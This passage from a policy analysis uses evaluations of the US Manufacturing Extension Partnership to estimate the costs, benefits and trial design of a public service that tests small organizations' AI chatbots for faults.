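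Even perfect matching would not remove the selection problem, which affects plants as much as farmers or doctors. *Measuring the Impact of the Manufacturing Extension Partnership* (Jarmin, 1996 working paper; revised version published 1999) compared 1,559 clients of eight early centers with 15,982 other plants in the same two states. Between 1987 and 1992, the clients' sales grew 11.3% more. But the clients were more than twice as large on average, and their sales had already been growing faster before they got help.

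To correct for this, Jarmin first estimated each plant's chance of becoming a client, partly from whether its metropolitan area had a center. A nearby center makes a plant more likely to ask for help but should not by itself change how fast the plant grows. After the correction, Jarmin found no clear effect on sales, but productivity, measured as value added per worker, still grew between 4.4% and 14.4% more at client plants, depending on the statistical model. Value added is what a plant's output is worth minus the materials and other inputs it buys.

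Ordowich and colleagues (2012), in *Evaluating the Impact of MEP Services on Establishment Performance*, repeated the analysis for 1997 to 2002. By then the partnership covered the whole country and most plants had a center within reach, so location no longer helped correct for selection. They tried two other methods, which gave opposite results.

An invented example shows how two statistical models can disagree about whether help raised productivity. Over five years, value added per worker rises from $110,000 to $112,000 at client plants and from $100,000 to $104,000 at other plants. A *difference-in-differences* model compares these changes and estimates the effect of the help as minus $2,000. A *lagged dependent variable* model compares plants that started at the same level. If plants typically keep half of any lead over the five years, plants that began at $110,000 should have reached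 $109,000 without help, so the estimated effect is plus $3,000. The first estimate is right if the clients' lead came from something permanent, such as better managers, and the second is right if it came from a lucky year. Researchers often cannot tell which from the data alone.

Lipscomb, Youtie and colleagues added the years 2002 to 2007 in *Evaluating the Impact of Manufacturing Extension Services on Establishment Performance* (2017), a study that NIST commissioned. They identified 38,067 manufacturers that the partnership had served since 1997 but could match only 20% of them with confidence. From 2002 to 2007, clients' productivity grew 1.0% more than other plants', which was not statistically significant. Their sales per production worker grew 2.6% more, a statistically significant difference. Clients were also more likely to survive, but this may be partly because owners who plan to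 close have little reason to ask for advice.

The results by plant size are the most relevant to an AI service. Clients with fewer than 20 employees did about 3% better than similar plants under both methods Ordowich and colleagues used. The gain was statistically significant under only one of them, although the abstract claims it was significant regardless of method. Clients with 100 to 499 employees did 6% to 7% worse. Free or cheap advice is unlikely to have damaged them that much, so many probably asked for help because they were already in trouble. Differences in which plants seek help could also have produced the 3% gain among the smallest clients.

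The fourth estimate is much larger. The Upjohn Institute's *Study finds 17:1 return on Manufacturing Extension Partnership program* (2024) reports that the $175 million the federal government spent in fiscal year 2023 brought in an extra $3.0 billion in personal income tax, a return of 17.2 to 1.

| Period | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1987–1992 | Unserved plants in two states | Productivity up 4.4% to 14.4%, no clear effect on sales |
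| 1997–2002 | Unserved plants nationwide | Positive by one method, negative by the other |
| 2002–2007 | Unserved plants nationwide | Productivity up 1.0% (not significant), sales per worker up 2.6% |
| 2023 | No comparison group | $17.20 in federal tax for each federal dollar |

### Why client surveys give larger numbers

*The National-Level Economic Impact of the Manufacturing Extension Partnership (MEP)* (Robey, Bolter and colleagues, 2020), an earlier edition of the study behind the 17-to-1 figure, explains the method. The partnership surveys its clients about the jobs, sales, savings and investments that resulted from its help. For fiscal year 2024, clients credited it with $15 billion in new and retained sales and more than 108,000 jobs, according to NIST's *MEP Economic Impacts Boost Business and Jobs* (2025). The researchers accept these answers as given and enter them in a model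 of the national economy, which adds jobs at suppliers and at the businesses where the new workers spend their wages. They then estimate the tax on all the extra income.

If a plant hires five people after a center's visit, while similar plants with no visit hire four, a comparison study would put the center's effect at one job. The owner may sincerely credit the center with all five, and if the model adds one job elsewhere for each of them, the total is ten. Some of those jobs also depend on business taken from competitors. When Robey and colleagues assumed that clients took no business from other firms, they got a return of 42 to 1 for 2019. When they allowed for competition, the return fell to 13 to 1.

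The ratio also leaves out the matching money from states, clients and other partners. Counting that money would cut the ratio from 17.2 to 8.6. The same approach gave nearly 9 to 1 for fiscal year 2016, according to NIST, and 18.1 to 1 for 2022, according to the Upjohn Institute. Better advice is unlikely to explain the whole increase.

Robey and colleagues acknowledge these limits and calculate that federal taxes would cover the federal cost even if only 7.5% of the reported effects were real. *An Evaluation of the MEP* (Youtie, 2013) reviewed 65 evaluations of the partnership. Several compared public and private benefits with costs and found ratios between 1 to 1 and 3 to 1. A Pennsylvania study reported 22 to 1, while one in Wisconsin found returns to taxpayers from slightly below break-even to positive. The lower range is probably a better guide than 17 to 1.

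A modest effect could still justify the programme. The partnership costs about $350 million a year, including the match, and NIST counted 11,734 clients due for its survey in fiscal year 2024, which works out to about $30,000 per client. In a plant with 50 workers who each add $100,000 of value a year, a 1% gain is worth $50,000 a year. A plant with ten such workers would need a 3% gain to cover the cost in one year. However, gains this small are hard to distinguish from zero in the comparison studies.

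### Why safety is harder to value

A plant owner can at least compare this year's sales with last year's, but a county that has its chatbot tested learns less from one year's results. If the chatbot has a 5% chance of causing a serious incident each year, a year without one is almost no evidence that the test helped, because the county had a 95% chance of such a year anyway.

A client survey would also miss the main benefits. The county could report how many hours its staff spent on repairs, but not that a family kept food aid it would otherwise have lost. The service might appear to cause harm, because staff who have learned to recognize AI incidents will report more of them.

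Additionality is easier to estimate for repairs than for incidents. According to Youtie, two-thirds of the Georgia manufacturing center's customers acted on its recommendations, while nearly 30% of Massachusetts customers said they would not have made their changes without help. The figures come from different questions in different states, but together they suggest that many clients who act would have acted anyway. An AI service could ask each client, before the first visit, to list the faults it knows about and the repairs it plans, then count only repairs missing from that list as additional. The service would still get credit for some faults that the client would have found later.

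### A break-even calculation

The number of serious incidents that a service prevents in a year is roughly

incidents avoided = *N* × *a* × *q* × *e*

where *N* is the number of engagements, *a* is the share of clients that make a fix because of the service, *q* is the yearly chance of a serious incident at a client, and *e* is the proportion by which the fix reduces that chance. With invented values of 50 engagements, 50%, 5% and 40%, the answer is 50 × 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.5, or one incident every two years. If the service costs $1 million a year, it breaks even in one year only if an incident costs $2 million.

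| Change to the example | Incidents avoided | Break-even cost of one incident |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | $2 million |
| *a* is 20% | 0.2 | $5 million |
| *q* is 1% | 0.1 | $10 million |
| *q* is 20% | 2 | $500,000 |
| *N* is 100 for the same budget | 1 | $1 million |
| Each fix lasts three years | 1.5 over three years | $670,000 |
| *a* is 20%, *q* is 1%, *e* is 20% | 0.02 | $50 million |
| *N* is 100, *q* is 20%, *e* is 80% | 8 | $125,000 |

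The last two rows differ by a factor of 400, and nobody has the data to rule out either. The chance of an incident, *q*, is the least certain input, because no organization collects incident reports from small deployers. *q* also depends on the definition of "serious". A broad definition raises *q* but lowers the average cost of an incident, so an advocate who takes *q* from a broad definition and the cost from a narrow one will exaggerate the benefits.

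The service has some control over *q*, because it can choose to test the riskiest systems first, such as the clinic's triage assistant, which missed 12% of emergencies in its test. If a repair prevented 30 missed emergencies a year, and one in 60 of them would have ended in a death, the repair would save one life every two years. US agencies commonly value preventing a death at more than $10 million, so this repair would be worth over $5 million a year, five times the service's budget. The service would be worth its cost even if the other 49 engagements achieved nothing. Youtie reports a similar pattern in manufacturing extension, where a small number of clients accounted for most of the benefits and many had little or none.

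Ordinary errors, which the formula omits, may matter just as much. If a county's chatbot handles 10,000 conversations a month and a repair cuts its error rate from 3% to 1%, residents get 2,400 fewer wrong answers a year. If each wrong answer costs them an average of $20 in wasted time or lost benefits, the repair saves them $48,000 a year. If 25 of the 50 clients made a similar repair, the total savings would be $1.2 million, slightly more than the service costs. With a tenth of the traffic, the savings would be only $120,000, so the service should ask applicants how many people use their system.

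The calculation omits some costs too. Clients spend staff time on tests and repairs. If that time costs as much as the service itself, an incident in the first example would have to cost $4 million for the benefits to cover both. False assurance could even make *e* negative.

### Other uses of the same money

A service that breaks even may still be a poor choice if another use of $1 million would prevent more harm. The table compares five uses, with *q* at 5% throughout. All the inputs are invented. The last column includes what clients pay for testing, but not the cost of repairs.

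| Use of $1 million | Clients reached | *a* | *e* | Incidents avoided | Break-even, public cost only | Break-even, all testing costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension visits | 50 | 50% | 40% | 0.5 | $2 million | $2 million |
| Tests of ten shared products, with fixes by vendors | 2,000 | 50% | 20% | 10 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Free tools and templates | 2,000 | 2% | 20% | 0.4 | $2.5 million | $3.8 million |
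| Vouchers of $5,000 | 200 | 20% | 40% | 0.8 | $1.3 million | $3 million |
| Enforcement of a testing duty | 500 | 30% | 20% | 1.5 | $670,000 | $4.7 million |

Testing shared products does best by a wide margin, because one repair by the vendor reaches every customer. The example assumes that each product has 200 clients and costs $100,000 to test. It also assumes that a vendor's fix reduces risk half as much as a local one, because the vendor can't correct a county's old leaflets. Even if the tests led only one vendor in twenty to make a repair, they would prevent twice as many incidents as the visits. The advantage disappears when each product has only about ten clients. A service should therefore spend heavily on testing products that many of its clients share, and keep visits for unusual products, local documents, and systems whose failures could kill someone. Those visits would also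 help it decide which shared products to test.

In the table, free tools look nearly as good as visits, but this depends on 40 of the 2,000 organizations making a fix they would not otherwise have made. The total cost estimate assumes that 100 of the 2,000 each spend $5,000 in staff time to use the tools. In later years the tools would cost only what it takes to keep them up to date, so a government should probably publish them whatever else it does.

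Vouchers and mandatory testing look cheap mainly because the organizations being tested pay some or all of the cost. If a test costs $12,000, the 200 clients with vouchers would contribute $1.4 million of their own money, and the 500 organizations required to test would pay $6 million. Charging them can be fair, since they chose to use the systems, but their spending is still a cost, and leaving it out would repeat the partnership's habit of comparing benefits with federal spending alone. Reluctant organizations might also buy the cheapest test that satisfies the law, so the table uses a smaller reduction in risk for them than for clients of the extension service.

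### Whether a public service would displace private testers

A free public test is a waste if the client would have bought a similar one. If 10 of the 50 clients would otherwise have hired a private tester and made the same repairs, serving them adds nothing to *a* but takes up a fifth of the service's time. Private testers would lose those 10 customers and might leave the market, making small organizations even more dependent on the public service.

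Critics have made this complaint about manufacturing extension for two decades. According to Youtie, a White House budget review in 2002 found no clear evidence that private firms were unable to provide similar services. In 2010 a national commission on the federal deficit recommended ending the funding, partly because such services already existed in the private sector. The best opposing evidence comes from surveys in the 1990s, in which 73% of manufacturers' responses suggested that the partnership complemented consultants' work, and only 7% of its clients said it offered the same services. But an association of the centers sponsored that research, and consultants who have lost business are more likely to notice displacement than clients who have received subsidized help.

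Anderson and Feder offer a way to decide which parts of a service should be public. General information is hard to sell because people who have not paid can easily get it from those who have. Advice for one farm is easier to sell, so they see less reason for a government to provide it. Where public money is necessary, they generally prefer to spend it on private delivery. By this reasoning, shared test questions and warnings about faulty products belong in the public service, while private firms could test individual chatbots. The harm to third parties is a reason to subsidize those tests too, but not necessarily to have public employees run them.

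Displacement will depend mostly on whom the service accepts. A hospital group probably buys tests from private firms already, but a charity with no technical staff is unlikely to. An AI service could turn away organizations with qualified staff, as the factory energy audits did. It could also buy some of its tests from private firms, and refer clients to those firms after a free first test has shown the clients what testing is for. Pressure to raise fees works against such rules. In a 2011 review that Youtie cites, 80% of manufacturing centers said they were likely to give priority to projects with larger clients that bring in revenue.

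### How to run a trial

Jarmin wrote in 1996 that evaluators would ideally assign firms to receive help at random, but that nobody had done this for manufacturing extension or was likely to. An AI service could assign help at random from the start. If 110 eligible organizations apply in a year and the service can test only 55, a lottery is at least as fair as taking them in order of arrival. In this *staggered* trial, the rest would be tested the following year and serve as the comparison group until then.

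The trial could not use serious incidents as its main outcome. Under the assumptions of the first break-even example, the service would lower the yearly chance of an incident from 5% to 4%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change from *p*₁ to *p*₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

organizations. For 5% and 4%, that is about 6,700 in each group. At 50 engagements a year, one service would need 135 years to treat them.

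A better main outcome is whether a system still has a serious fault one year after the lottery. If half of the comparison group's systems have one, compared with a quarter of the systems the service has helped, the formula gives 55 organizations in each group. The comparison group's final test can also be the first test in its own engagement with the service, so it adds little to the cost. The service should not test the comparison group at the start, because it could not ethically find a dangerous fault and say nothing for a year.

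The final tests should use new questions, and the people who score the answers should not know which group each system belongs to. The trial should also record whether each system still answers ordinary questions usefully and how many wrong answers reach the public after any human review.

A harder problem is that clients share products. If the service persuades a vendor to fix a fault for one county, the vendor may fix it for the comparison counties too. The trial would then find no difference, even though the service had worked. One solution is to assign whole products to a group, so that all the clients of one vendor's chatbot get help in the same year. But clients of the same product tend to have the same faults, so each one adds less information. With ten clients per product and a correlation of 0.3 between them, the sample must grow by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, to about 200 clients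 and 20 products in each group. Four hubs that each did 50 tests a year could manage that together.

Refusals also weaken a trial. If the lottery covered all eligible organizations and only 60% of those offered help accepted it, each group would need about 170 members instead of 55, even without the problem of shared products. The Colombian consulting trial avoided most of this loss by randomizing among firms that had applied. An AI trial could do the same, but its results would then apply only to organizations willing to ask for help. The three rounds of AI-Ready America hubs already start at different times, but their order is not random. The strongest applicants will probably start first, so a simple comparison of earlier and later hubs would overstate the program's benefits.

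To choose between the options in the table, a government could add a third group, whose members would get test results for their product but no visit. If this group repaired as many faults as the clients who got visits, the visits would be hard to justify.

Even a successful trial would not show *q* or the cost of an incident, so the service would also need records from its incident desk. With complete reports from 2,000 organizations, the desk could estimate a 5% yearly chance of an incident to within about one percentage point after one year. If members reported only half of their incidents, the estimate would be just as precise but would come out at 2.5%, and the service would look half as valuable as it was.
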